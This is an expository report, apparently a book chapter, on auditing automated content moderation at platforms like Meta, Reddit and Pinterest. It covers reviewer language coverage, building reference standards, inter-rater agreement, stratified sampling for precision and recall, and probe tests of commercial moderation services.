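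Errors in this area may not be rare. Meta (2025) reports that Facebook removed 377,837 items in the EU under its rules on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity in the first half of that year, about three-quarters of them automatically. It received 55,618 complaints about such removals and restored 25,689 items, equivalent to 46 percent of the complaints, compared with 35 percent for ordinary Facebook content as a whole. These figures do not measure errors in hash lists, because some of the restored items belong to complaints from earlier periods and the category covers more than illegal images, but they suggest that removals in this category need auditing as much as any others.

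An auditor can check part of the process without viewing anything illegal. The auditor can use records to check how many people confirmed each entry before it joined a list, and what the company did after a successful appeal. The auditor can also run harmless pictures through the matching software and count the false matches. But only someone with legal permission to view the illegal material can check whether the entries are correct. Meta re-reviews an entry in its own matching lists when the entry produces abnormal signals, such as an unusual rate of successful appeals. A wrong entry could stay on a list for years if nobody appeals against it.

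### Languages without reviewers

Meta says its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Auditing decisions in all of those languages would require people who can read them, and Meta reports having few reviewers for some. The table lists reviewer numbers and reversal rates for selected languages from Meta's EU report for the first half of 2025. The reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the reversal rates are for Facebook alone.

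| Language | Reviewers | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

These figures may mean that Facebook's software is three times as reliable in Irish as in Spanish, but the low reversal rate in Irish could also mean that few people appealed or that nobody who heard the appeals could recognise a mistake. Meta does not say who reversed the Irish decisions, though some of its English-language reviewers may also read Irish. The reversal rate also leaves out missed violations. Maltese has only one reviewer, so no colleague can give a second opinion. If that person both decides cases and supplies the judgements for an audit, the audit compares the reviewer's decisions with their own judgements.

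The gap persisted in the next half-year. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram published performance figures for all 24 official EU languages. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that none of the eight platforms had reviewers for all 24. Meta therefore reported how well its software performed in at least one language for which it reported no reviewers. The study also found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking reviewers and that TikTok had cut its own from 27 to 11 since 2023. Social Media Today reports that Meta's total number of reviewers for the EU has since fallen from about 7,700 to about 5,900, so it has fewer people to check software that covers more languages.

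Claims about coverage can be true and still leave a language out. In 2024 TikTok said that it covered at least one official language of every EU country, but Kroet (2024) pointed out that it had no reviewers dedicated to Maltese or Irish. English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland. Meta's 98 percent may have a similar weakness, because a person who speaks Quechua and Spanish could count as covered if the system handled only Spanish. According to the *Series Editor's Preface* to Janny Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, more than half of the world's people lack strong digital support for their first language.

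A company without reviewers for a language can translate the posts and have other reviewers judge the translations. Lien and Vishwanath found a leaked 2022 document showing that Facebook had done this with Google Translate. One Mandarin post that meant "You go die" came out as "Monkey", so an auditor who read only the translation could not know that a threat or insult was missing. They asked 88 people in Taiwan about four such posts in the original and 175 people in the United States about the translations. The two groups differed significantly on three of the posts, and in most cases the Mandarin readers were more likely to object. The study is small, the respondents were not trained reviewers, and nobody saw an accurate English translation, so some of the difference may be cultural. Translation software has also improved.

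Lien and Vishwanath suggest asking randomly chosen local users instead. These users would know the language but not the policy. For small languages, it would probably be better to pay several native speakers to judge a sample a few times a year, with a policy specialist available to explain the exceptions. This would cost far less than a permanent team, and a second speaker could check the first one's decisions.

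### Working conditions

People can moderate content for years without becoming good at auditing. Reviewers often handle hundreds of posts a day and have only seconds for each, which leaves little time to look up an exception or find out why an earlier decision was wrong. A former contract reviewer for Meta told Bloomberg that users' appeals against senseless automated removals added to his work, because he still had to meet his daily quota.

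Some of the work no longer involves deciding cases. The TikTok reviewer who described the fuel gauge also had to answer strings of narrow questions about a fight, such as whether a hand came down at a particular speed, whether there was an impact, and whether there was blood. Answering them may help train software, but it gives the reviewer little practice at judging whether the whole video breaks the rule, which an auditor needs to be able to do.

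Platforms then lose the skill reviewers have built up, through outsourcing and turnover. When a contract ends, the platform loses the people who could explain the past decisions it still has on record. Telus, a contractor for Meta, cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in 2025. The TikTok reviewer, because of depression, did not intend to stay in the job longer than four years.

Reviewers also learn more if their findings have consequences. Meta says that after launching an automated tool, it monitors the number of actions and appeals and the rate at which appeals succeed. If these look abnormal, engineers may investigate, send a sample to people for labelling or withdraw the tool. A reviewer who notices the same mistake in ten posts may be able to reverse those ten decisions, but needs a way to get engineers to investigate the cause and report back.

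## Deciding which moderation decisions count as wrong

Even an auditor with the right skills and a complete record of a decision needs a reference standard, which is the judgement they compare the decision with to score it as right or wrong. This judgement usually comes from trained people who apply the written policy to the same post.

A change in the standard can change a platform's figures even if users' behaviour stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of adult nudity and of violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The same report puts precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, but these figures also depend on someone's judgment of which removals were correct.

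### A speech in the Pakistani parliament

In May 2023, a Pakistani news outlet posted a video on Facebook in which a politician told parliament that the country would not heal until it hanged public officials, including himself. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's systems flagged the video 45 times between June and September as possibly violating its rule on violence and incitement. Frontline reviewers looked at only two of these reports, and one found a violation while the other did not. The outlet belonged to Meta's cross-check program, which gives some accounts an extra review, so the video stayed up pending review by policy and subject experts. They found no violation, and the Board agreed.

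An audit that relied on the reviewer who found a violation would have counted the video as a missed violation. An audit that relied on the experts would have counted 45 false alarms by Meta's systems about the same post. Informed outsiders disagreed too. Khan (2024), writing for the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, argued in *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)* that Meta should have taken the video down.

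Meta told the Board that the outlet had posted the speech to inform people, which Meta's rules allow, and that the threat was rhetorical anyway. It added that reviewers working at scale can struggle to tell rhetoric from a credible threat. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small moderation model, describes the division of labour behind this problem. Companies write black-and-white rules for frontline reviewers, which leave little room for personal judgement. The teams who are allowed to weigh the wider context work slowly and see only a tiny fraction of cases.

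A reviewer can follow every instruction and still remove a post that experts with the full context would keep, so an organisation has to decide what it wants to measure. It should score reviewers against the frontline rules if it wants to know whether they follow their instructions, but it needs the experts' answer if it wants to know whether users get the right result.

An audit also has to specify which version of the policy it applies. When the outlet posted the video, the exception for raising awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, so an outside auditor using the public rules could reasonably have concluded that Meta had missed a violation. Meta applied the rules in force when it reviewed the video, while the Oversight Board used a version from December 2023 that made the exception public. Both versions led to the same result, but they won't always. To judge a past decision,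 an auditor should apply the rules in force when it was made, even if the platform then uses its current rules to decide whether the post can stay.

### Building the standard

At least two trained people should judge each post without seeing each other's answers or the software's. Where they disagree, a senior panel decides and writes down its reasons. If the panel finds the policy unclear, policy staff amend it, and the auditors re-examine any earlier posts that the amendment affects.

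In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from Bluesky in much this way. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random set. They settled 21 of these by discussion, refining their guidelines as they went, and a third annotator decided the other 10. Even with the refined guidelines, the two annotators disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated and 120 posts close to those, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. They agreed on every post in a set of safe posts. A standard that consists mainly of ordinary posts will therefore look more reliable than it is for borderline posts, where most of the difficult decisions fall.

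Teams under time pressure often accept less independent labels. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots for legal help, two reviewers checked existing labels on 200 conversations instead of labelling them from scratch. The paper warns that these labels may have anchored their judgement. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues had professional reviewers label 1,500 videos and a senior colleague verify a sample. This catches careless work, but a person who verifies a label is probably influenced by it.

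Written reasons matter because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In a case about news reporting on a terrorist regime, two of Meta's reviewers found a violation, but the Oversight Board found none. The Board took the shared mistake as a sign that Meta's guidance was unclear about how its ban on praise fitted with its allowance for reporting. Meta could not explain the error to the Board because it required moderators only to classify the post, not to record their reasons.

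Clearer rules can reduce this kind of confusion. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, a paper from Reddit, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) used a language model to check 37,286 decisions from one large community against three versions of its rules. Given only the rule headings, the model found that the rules could also have supported the opposite decision in 18.2 percent of cases. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8 percent, and the full text, with exceptions and worked examples, to 7.4 percent. A policy team with little time should probably write the short descriptions first. Some ambiguity will remain, and Reddit wants to keep some because very specific rules can create loopholes.

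### Votes, rulings and recorded disagreement

A majority vote is a simple way to turn several judgements into one, and no single person controls the result. But a vote of three to two produces the same label as a unanimous one, even though replacing one panel member could have reversed it. Voting can also favour the people who know least about a post. If three of five reviewers don't know that a group has reclaimed a slur, they outvote the two who do. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about panel review on Reddit, cites the related argument that majority votes can reinforce the views of dominant social groups.

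Some scoring methods also leave out the posts that are hardest to judge. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five annotators could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and one of the agreement scores excluded every example that the majority called uncertain. An audit scored this way would give no information about the posts that most reviewers found doubtful.

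Expert adjudication works better for posts that require unusual knowledge, but it takes more time and makes the standard depend on very few people. If a senior adjudicator gradually becomes stricter about insults, the measured error rate will change, and people will wrongly attribute the change to the software.

An organisation can also keep each reviewer's judgement alongside the final decision. Auditors can then report separate error rates for posts on which reviewers agreed and posts on which they disagreed, and check whether the contested posts ever reach a person. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be most confident about some of the satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language that people disagree about. That warning is based on one group of raters, and other communities may disagree about different posts.

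Even with a record of disagreement, a platform still has to decide whether to remove a post. The most useful arrangement is probably for experts to rule on disputed posts and for the platform to keep the original votes. Koshy and colleagues tried to save work by predicting which cases would divide moderators and sending only those to a panel. On a large public dataset, using panels for a third of the cases gave nearly the same consistency as using them for all. On a smaller dataset built around a real Reddit rule, they needed panels for 60 percent of the cases.

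### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can make a standard look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts, each marks 10 percent as violations, and they agree on 90 percent:

| | Reviewer B: violation | Reviewer B: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: violation | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewer A: no violation | 50 | 850 |

If the two reviewers had marked posts at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 82 percent of posts by chance, both marking 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and both passing 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is this low because, as the table shows, when one reviewer finds a violation, the other agrees only half the time.

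Kappa can also be misleading, because it tends to fall when one answer is very common. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed more than 97 percent of the time on whether posts were scams, yet kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages. The paper attributes this partly to the rarity of scams and partly to the difficulty of labelling them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) faced the same problem with a different kind of label, and also reports an adjusted kappa. With two possible answers, that measure is twice the raw agreement minus one (0.80 in the example), so it adds no information beyond the raw agreement. Publishing the four numbers in the table would be better.

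Agreement figures for professional reviewers at large platforms are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from volunteer moderators on Reddit. Koshy and colleagues describe one study in which moderators disagreed with each other on 23 percent of 222 comments, with a kappa of 0.46, and another in which they disagreed on 13 percent of 134. The moderators' answers differed more often from what had happened to the comments, in 28 and 26 percent of comparisons. Past decisions may therefore be a poorer standard than a fresh judgement by the same kind of people.

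Written rules improve agreement between reviewers, but only to a limited extent. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), agreement between annotators judging Arabic Facebook posts had a kappa of 0.522 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.366 when they gave their own opinion. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) cites a customary threshold of 0.8 for a related measure, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The Reddit and Facebook figures fall well short of both. A platform has to enforce its rule on hate speech even if people cannot label hate speech consistently, whereas a researcher can drop the category. The platform can at least publish the agreement figure beside the error rate, since a reported error rate of 5 percent means little if two careful reviewers disagree on 10 percent of the same posts.

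### Scoring a model against its own teachers

Companies such as Meta use past moderation decisions to train models because these decisions are cheap and plentiful. But if a company also uses them as the reference standard, it treats reviewers' mistakes as correct answers. Suppose reviewers wrongly removed 30 posts in a test set because they mistook a reclaimed slur for an insult. The test would count a model that had learned the same mistake as right on all 30 posts, and a model that correctly left them up as wrong on all 30.

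O'Herlihy and Català found signs of this problem at Reddit. In a sample of 19,899 decisions chosen to include many contested cases, a moderation model's decision differed from the human moderators' 6,760 times. An ordinary accuracy score would treat all of these differences as the model's errors. A second model checked the decisions against the written rules and found support for the moderation model's decision in 5,449 of the 6,760 cases, or 81 percent. It also found that in about 6 percent of cases, the moderation model and the human made the same decision but the rules did not support it.

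That doesn't mean the moderators were wrong 81 percent of the time. The checking model accepted any decision that the rules could plausibly support, and sometimes the rules could support either answer. Moderators may also have been enforcing their community's unwritten norms. The checking model was a language model, and people rated only 30 cases to validate it. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.66. The study is good evidence that disagreement with past decisions is a poor measure of error, but weaker evidence about how many of those decisions were mistaken.

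The standard also goes out of date. Once reviewers no longer judge posts in their daily work, a company may be tempted to keep testing its model on the last large set of their judgements. The model can still score well on that set even if it handles this year's slang badly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* suggests replacing fixed test sets with continuous collection of new posts, though people would still have to judge those posts.

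### What "fewer mistakes than humans" can mean

Meta's claim that its software makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans depends partly on who those humans were. Meta tests its models against experienced reviewers. If those reviewers also set the standard, the software cannot beat them, because every disagreement counts as its mistake. The 13 percent must then come from a comparison with other reviewers. That result is useful if the software will take over those other reviewers' work, but it gives no reason to think the software could replace the experts.

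The choice of test posts can change whether software or human reviewers make fewer mistakes. Of the 1,500 videos in Levi and colleagues' test set, 823, or 55 percent, contained something that advertisers might want to avoid. On a whole platform, perhaps 1 percent of posts break a given rule. Suppose software catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable posts, while reviewers catch 75 percent and wrongly flag 1 percent. If 55 percent of posts were violations, the software would make about 8 mistakes per 100 posts and the reviewers about 14. At 1 percent, the software would make about 5 and the reviewers about 1. Reviewers and models also need to see the same material, so Levi and colleagues limited both to the first minute of longer videos.

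The people who judge moderation decisions should not know which ones the machine made. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used a blind test of this kind to compare labels for distorted patterns of thinking. Three experts reviewed 101 texts on which a language model and the existing reference labels disagreed. They saw the two labels in random order, without knowing the origin of either, and could choose one, both, neither or part of one. Their choices split almost evenly between the model and the reference labels. The experts also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.44 for one pair and 0.16 and 0.11 for the others, and the paper concludes that the test was inconclusive. A moderation company with a similar result could not claim that either the machine or its reviewers made better decisions. Its test would also need to include posts on which the machine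 and the reviewers agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

Small gains in accuracy are especially sensitive to who judges the decisions. If a panel found that reviewers erred on 10 percent of posts and software on 8.7 percent, reversing its ruling on one post in every hundred could make the reviewers more accurate. If the reversed rulings were all on posts where the panel had found the reviewers wrong and the software right, the reviewers' error rate would fall to 9 percent and the software's would rise to 9.7 percent.

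For outsiders to test such a claim, the company would have to publish:

- who the human reviewers were, how long they had for each post and what they could see
- how it chose the posts, with the number for each rule and language
- the versions of the policy and the model, the threshold, and whether the model had trained on any of the test posts
- who judged the answers, whether they knew which came from the machine, and how often they agreed before any discussion
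- the wrongful removals and missed violations on each side, counted separately.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs want separate results for different cultures and conflict zones, which would also require judges who know those places. A company may have good reasons to withhold the posts themselves, since some are private or illegal. It could instead let an independent panel judge a sample of them again under confidentiality, then publish how often the panel agreed with the company's judges.

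## Sampling decisions and estimating error rates

Auditors with a reference standard still cannot judge every post, so they estimate error rates from a sample. They define the population of decisions, choose the error to measure, divide the population into groups, draw the sample, weight the results and report the uncertainty. An invented platform shows how much each step matters. Its users publish 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 break the rules, and software decides all of them:

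| | Breaks the rules | Does not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 81,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Left up | 19,000 | 9,891,000 | 9,910,000 |

The software's true precision is 90 percent and its true recall is 81 percent. The auditors know only the totals on the right and have to estimate the rest.

### Defining the population and the error

The population is the full set of decisions that the result should describe. Auditors must decide whether it includes comments, private messages, copies caught by a matching bank, and posts that users deleted before anyone could check them. Published figures usually leave something out. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company's precision figure covers most of its enforcement actions. Meta estimates prevalence for the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 percent of views, excluding private conversations.

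Incomplete records can also prevent auditors from separating software decisions from human ones. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) estimated recall for six Reddit communities. They had no record of whether software or a moderator had removed a comment, so their results describe moderation as a whole and don't give error rates for the software.

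The same mistakes can produce very different figures. On the invented platform, the 9,000 wrongful removals are 10 percent of removals but only 0.09 percent of all posts. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that its precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. The second figure sounds much better, but it will be low for any platform that removes little. Auditors also cannot replace recall with the share of removed posts that software found before a user reported them. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this share, then over 97 percent for hate speech, did not show what the company was missing.

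Auditors also have to choose whether to count posts or views. Meta's prevalence figure counts views, so a missed post that a million people see weighs far more than one that nobody sees. Counting views better measures harm to users, while counting posts, as the invented audit does, better measures how reliably the software decides individual posts.

### What 1,000 posts can show

To estimate precision, the auditors draw 1,000 of the 90,000 removals at random, giving each the same chance of selection. They find about 100 wrongful removals, which puts precision at 90 percent. Another 1,000 removals would give a slightly different answer, so they add a 95 percent confidence interval. If they repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* posts, the interval is roughly

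*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, so precision probably lies between 88.1 and 91.9 percent. If the next day's sample gave 88 percent, the drop could easily be chance. Halving the margin would take four times as many posts. The margin hardly depends on the platform's size, so 1,000 removals would work almost as well for a platform that removed nine million posts a day.

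A sample of 1,000 posts left up is much less useful. The 19,000 misses are spread over 9.91 million posts, so the auditors would expect to find about two. The formula above is unreliable for such small counts, but if they find two, an exact method gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.72 percent. Across the platform, that is between 2,400 and 71,000 missed violations, and a recall between 53 and 97 percent. About one sample in seven would contain no misses, and a careless auditor might then report that the software misses nothing.

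Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen posts auditors need to judge to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95 percent confidence. Auditors need 865 posts if the rate is 10 percent, 9,508 if it is 1 percent and 95,941 if it is 0.1 percent. On the invented platform, where the software missed a violation in 0.19 percent of the posts it left up, they would need about 50,000.

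### Dividing the posts left up by score

Auditors can reduce that number by using the classifier's scores. Suppose the 100,000 posts that scored just below the removal threshold contain 12,000 of the misses, and the other 9.81 million contain 7,000. The auditors draw a separate random sample from each group. The table gives typical results for two sample sizes.

| Group | Posts sampled | Misses found | Estimated misses in the group (95% interval) |
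|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 120 | 12,000 (10,000 to 14,000) |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12,000 (11,400 to 12,600) |
| All other posts left up | 1,000 | 1 | 9,800 (250 to 55,000) |
| All other posts left up | 10,000 | 7 | 6,900 (2,800 to 14,100) |

A sample of 1,000 posts is plenty for the group just below the threshold but nearly worthless for the rest, where about half of such samples would contain no misses. The auditors should therefore judge 1,000 posts from the small group just below the threshold and 10,000 from the large group. These samples give an estimate of about 18,900 misses, with an interval from roughly 14,000 to 26,000, which puts recall between about 75 and 85 percent. If the auditors drew 11,000 posts without dividing them into groups, the interval would run from about 12,000 to 29,000, and they would need about 24,000 posts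 to match the narrower interval.

In the best split, which follows a formula from Wei and colleagues, each group's share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate of misses in that group. This gives about 1,200 posts from the small group and 9,800 from the large one. The large group gets most of the sample because its size outweighs its low rate of misses, which would normally be a reason to sample it lightly.

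Auditors do not know these rates in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend first judging a small pilot sample, such as 50 posts from each group. They then add one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable post to each group's pilot, so that the formula does not leave out a group just because its pilot contained no violations.

The reduction in judgements varies in practice. Wei and colleagues tested the method on an archive of comments from news sites, after a simple keyword filter had removed some of them. Toxic comments made up 4.1 percent of the rest. Random sampling needed 2,247 judgements to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, and sampling from eight score groups needed about 940. In the six Reddit communities, the method reduced the number of judgements by between 15 and 42 percent. A poor classifier makes the groups less useful but does not bias the estimate,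 because people still judge the sampled posts and the sample includes posts from every group.

### Why confident misses cost so much

About one in eight of the posts just below the threshold is a miss, compared with one in 1,400 of the rest. To collect 100 misses for engineers to study, auditors would have to read about 830 posts from just below the threshold or 140,000 from the rest. The annotator in the Reddit study judged about 600 comments an hour. At that pace, reading the 830 posts would take less than an hour and a half, and reading the 140,000 would take nearly six weeks of full-time work. Videos would take far longer. The classifier's scores cannot narrow the search among the remaining posts, because the misses there are posts it scored wrongly.

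Real platforms may be harder to audit than the invented one, where 1 percent of the posts left up contain 63 percent of the misses. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets drawn from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average across languages, 0.29 percent were hateful. The best available classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2 percent of scores, so roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful in that group and one in 670 among the rest. Twitter's own software may have ranked the tweets more accurately, since the study used publicly available models.

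A statistical model can extract more information from each judgement. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses a small set of labelled posts to estimate how likely a post with a given score is to break the rules, then applies the result to all the scored posts. But unless auditors label enough low-scoring posts, the model's estimate of how many of them break the rules depends mostly on an assumption about how the probability of a violation changes with the score.

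### Weighting the results and reporting the uncertainty

The auditors have to weight each sampled post by the number of posts it represents, which is 100 for the small group and 981 for the large group. The samples contain 120 and 7 misses respectively, so the estimate is 120 × 100 + 7 × 981, or 18,867. If the auditors pooled the two samples without weighting, they would have 127 misses in 11,000 posts. Applied to the 9.91 million posts left up, that rate would give 114,000 misses, six times the true number, because the pooled sample contains far too many posts from just below the threshold.

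Auditors can also give every post its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A post's chance rises with its views and its risk score, and the calculation divides each sampled post's contribution by that chance to correct for the uneven sampling. For three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Every post keeps at least a small chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for posts that auditors could never have drawn.

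Sampling can rely too heavily on the risk score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score in the standard way narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent compared with ignoring it. Favoring high scores much more strongly made the interval nearly three times as wide as it was with the standard method. The sample then contained very few low-scoring posts, and each carried a very large weight, so a single violation among them could change the estimate substantially.

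An audit report should give the number of posts judged and violations found in each group, as well as the estimate and its interval. If there are too few violations for a useful estimate, it can give an upper limit instead. Meta does this for violations that people rarely see, and its example is a limit of 4 in every 10,000 views for terrorist propaganda. An auditor who finds no violations in 1,000 posts can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. On the invented platform, that would still allow nearly 30,000 misses.

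Published summaries often omit the interval. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of the first half of the year at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. Its overview gives no range, so a reader cannot tell whether Instagram's enforcement was more accurate. An interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for auditors' mistakes. If auditors wrongly marked one acceptable post in every thousand as a violation, they would add about ten false misses to the seven real ones in the sample of 10,000.

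### Appeals and low-confidence cases

Platforms already have people review appealed posts and posts the software was unsure about, but error rates calculated from these posts can be misleading because they are not a random sample. Suppose users of the invented platform appeal against 10 percent of wrongful removals and 2 percent of correct ones. Auditors reviewing the appeals would see 900 wrongful removals among 2,520 cases and might conclude that 36 percent of removals were wrong, when the true figure is 10 percent. They would also see none of the 19,000 missed violations.

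User reports reveal some misses, but Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the prevalence they measured at Pinterest. Users leave many harms unreported, and some do not report content they sought out.

Checking only low-confidence cases biases the estimate in the other direction. An auditor who checked only the posts just below the threshold would find 12,000 misses and calculate a recall of 87 percent instead of 81. The error can grow if engineers respond to the audit by retraining the software on those posts. If misses just below the threshold then fell to 6,000 while confident misses rose to 13,000, the audit would give a recall of 93 percent, although the software would miss as many violations as before. Appeals and low-confidence cases help auditors find faults, but estimating how common those faults are requires a sample that could have included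 any decision.

### What a random sample overlooks

A good overall estimate can hide a serious failure in a small part of the platform. Suppose one language accounts for 450 of the 90,000 daily removals, and half of those are wrong. A sample of 1,000 removals would include about five in that language. If two of the five were wrong, the confidence interval for that language's error rate would run from 5 to 85 percent.

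The auditors can treat the language as a separate group and judge 200 of its removals, which would narrow the margin of error to 7 percentage points or less. They then have to weight those 200 removals to count for only 0.5 percent of the platform's total. Missed violations are a bigger problem, because a small language needs almost as large a sample as a big one. At the platform's average rate of misses, the auditors would again have to judge about 50,000 posts, and they may have only one or two people who can read them.

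Even very large samples can contain too few rare cases to support precise estimates. In the Twitter study, violent hate speech made up 0.025 percent of tweets. The study reports no sign that Twitter removed it more often than other hate speech, but notes that its tests could have detected only a sizable difference.

Some groups of users, such as gay people or people who write in a particular dialect, are harder still to sample separately because the platform's records rarely show who belongs to them. If the software keeps removing reclaimed slurs, a random sample may contain only one or two examples, which an auditor could easily take for isolated mistakes.

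Brief surges in errors can also disappear in an average. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If a bug doubled wrongful removals on the invented platform for two hours, it would add about 750. Precision for the day would fall from 90 to 89.3 percent, well within the margin of error of a 1,000-post sample, and the effect on a quarterly figure would be too small to notice. Auditors are more likely to catch such a bug if they track removals each hour and draw an extra sample when the number jumps.

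Pinterest's system alerts staff when a weekly average changes by more than chance could plausibly explain. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect changes of 5 to 6.5 percent from the usual level. Staff then have to find the cause, which may be unrelated to the software. Views of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent of all views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

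### Tests built to find particular failures

Auditors who suspect a particular weakness can write or collect posts that should expose it, such as insults without slurs or neutral sentences that mention a minority. These probe tests can produce hundreds of examples of a kind of post that a random sample would contain once or twice.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services that websites use to screen text. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four English-language datasets, each with equal amounts of hateful and acceptable text. The table gives the results for two of these datasets. Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites, and ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences, many of them hateful without using an obvious slur.

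| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | ToxiGen: acceptable text flagged | ToxiGen: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure may be a mistake, because the paper also reports an accuracy of 70.3 percent on the same test, which implies that OpenAI's service missed about 54 percent of the hateful text. Either way, every service missed a larger share of the hateful text in ToxiGen than in Civil Comments. Perspective, which belongs to Google's sister company Jigsaw, did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published. A service's results on its own developer's test set may therefore overstate how well it works.

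Averages across a dataset also hid failures for particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were hateful, so the service must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones.

To test whether the words for a group were themselves causing errors, Hartmann and colleagues changed only those words in each sentence. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with a word for a minority and one for the corresponding majority. Most minority terms raised the hate score, often only slightly, but the effect was especially strong for "gay". Terms for Latin American people usually lowered the score. Because the sentences in a pair are otherwise identical, this test depends much less than the others on anyone's judgement of what is hateful.

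The researchers also estimated how much each word had contributed to a wrong verdict, and two of them read about 2,000 of the errors. The services often flagged neutral descriptions of minorities, replies that criticised hate speech, and reclaimed slurs. They missed hateful sentences that contained positive words such as "lucky" or "brave". In some cases the two readers thought the service was right and the dataset's label was wrong.

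These results are more than two years old, and the services may have changed since. The results also depend on the threshold, which each website can set.

Even a current probe test cannot measure a platform's error rate, because its mix of posts is artificial. On Civil Comments, about 92 percent of the text that Amazon's service flagged was hateful. If the service made errors at the same rates on the invented platform, it would catch 91,900 violations but also flag 742,500 acceptable posts, so only 11 percent of the posts it flagged would be violations. The real figure would probably be higher, since most ordinary posts are easier to judge than the acceptable comments in a hate speech dataset. But the easier posts may not make up for the rarity of violations. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech classifiers on a random sample of tweets and found that academic datasets and probe tests had greatly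 overestimated the classifiers' performance.

Auditors can combine probe tests with random sampling. If a probe test shows that the software removes reclaimed slurs, they can search the platform's decisions for posts containing those words and treat those posts as a separate group in the next random sample. They can then use the sample to estimate how many users this failure affects.

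## Reviewing cases without deferring to the machine

A well-drawn sample gives a reliable error rate only if the auditors judge each case for themselves. On the invented platform, 1,000 randomly chosen removals contain about 100 wrongful ones. If the auditors can see the software's verdicts and accept half of its mistakes, they will find only 50 and report a precision of 95 percent instead of 90. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

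### How a visible verdict changes a judgement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that automation bias makes people follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system did not flag. Those tasks used older kinds of automation, but there is also evidence of the bias among people who use AI to make medical diagnoses. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. About a third of the experiments came from healthcare and none from content moderation.

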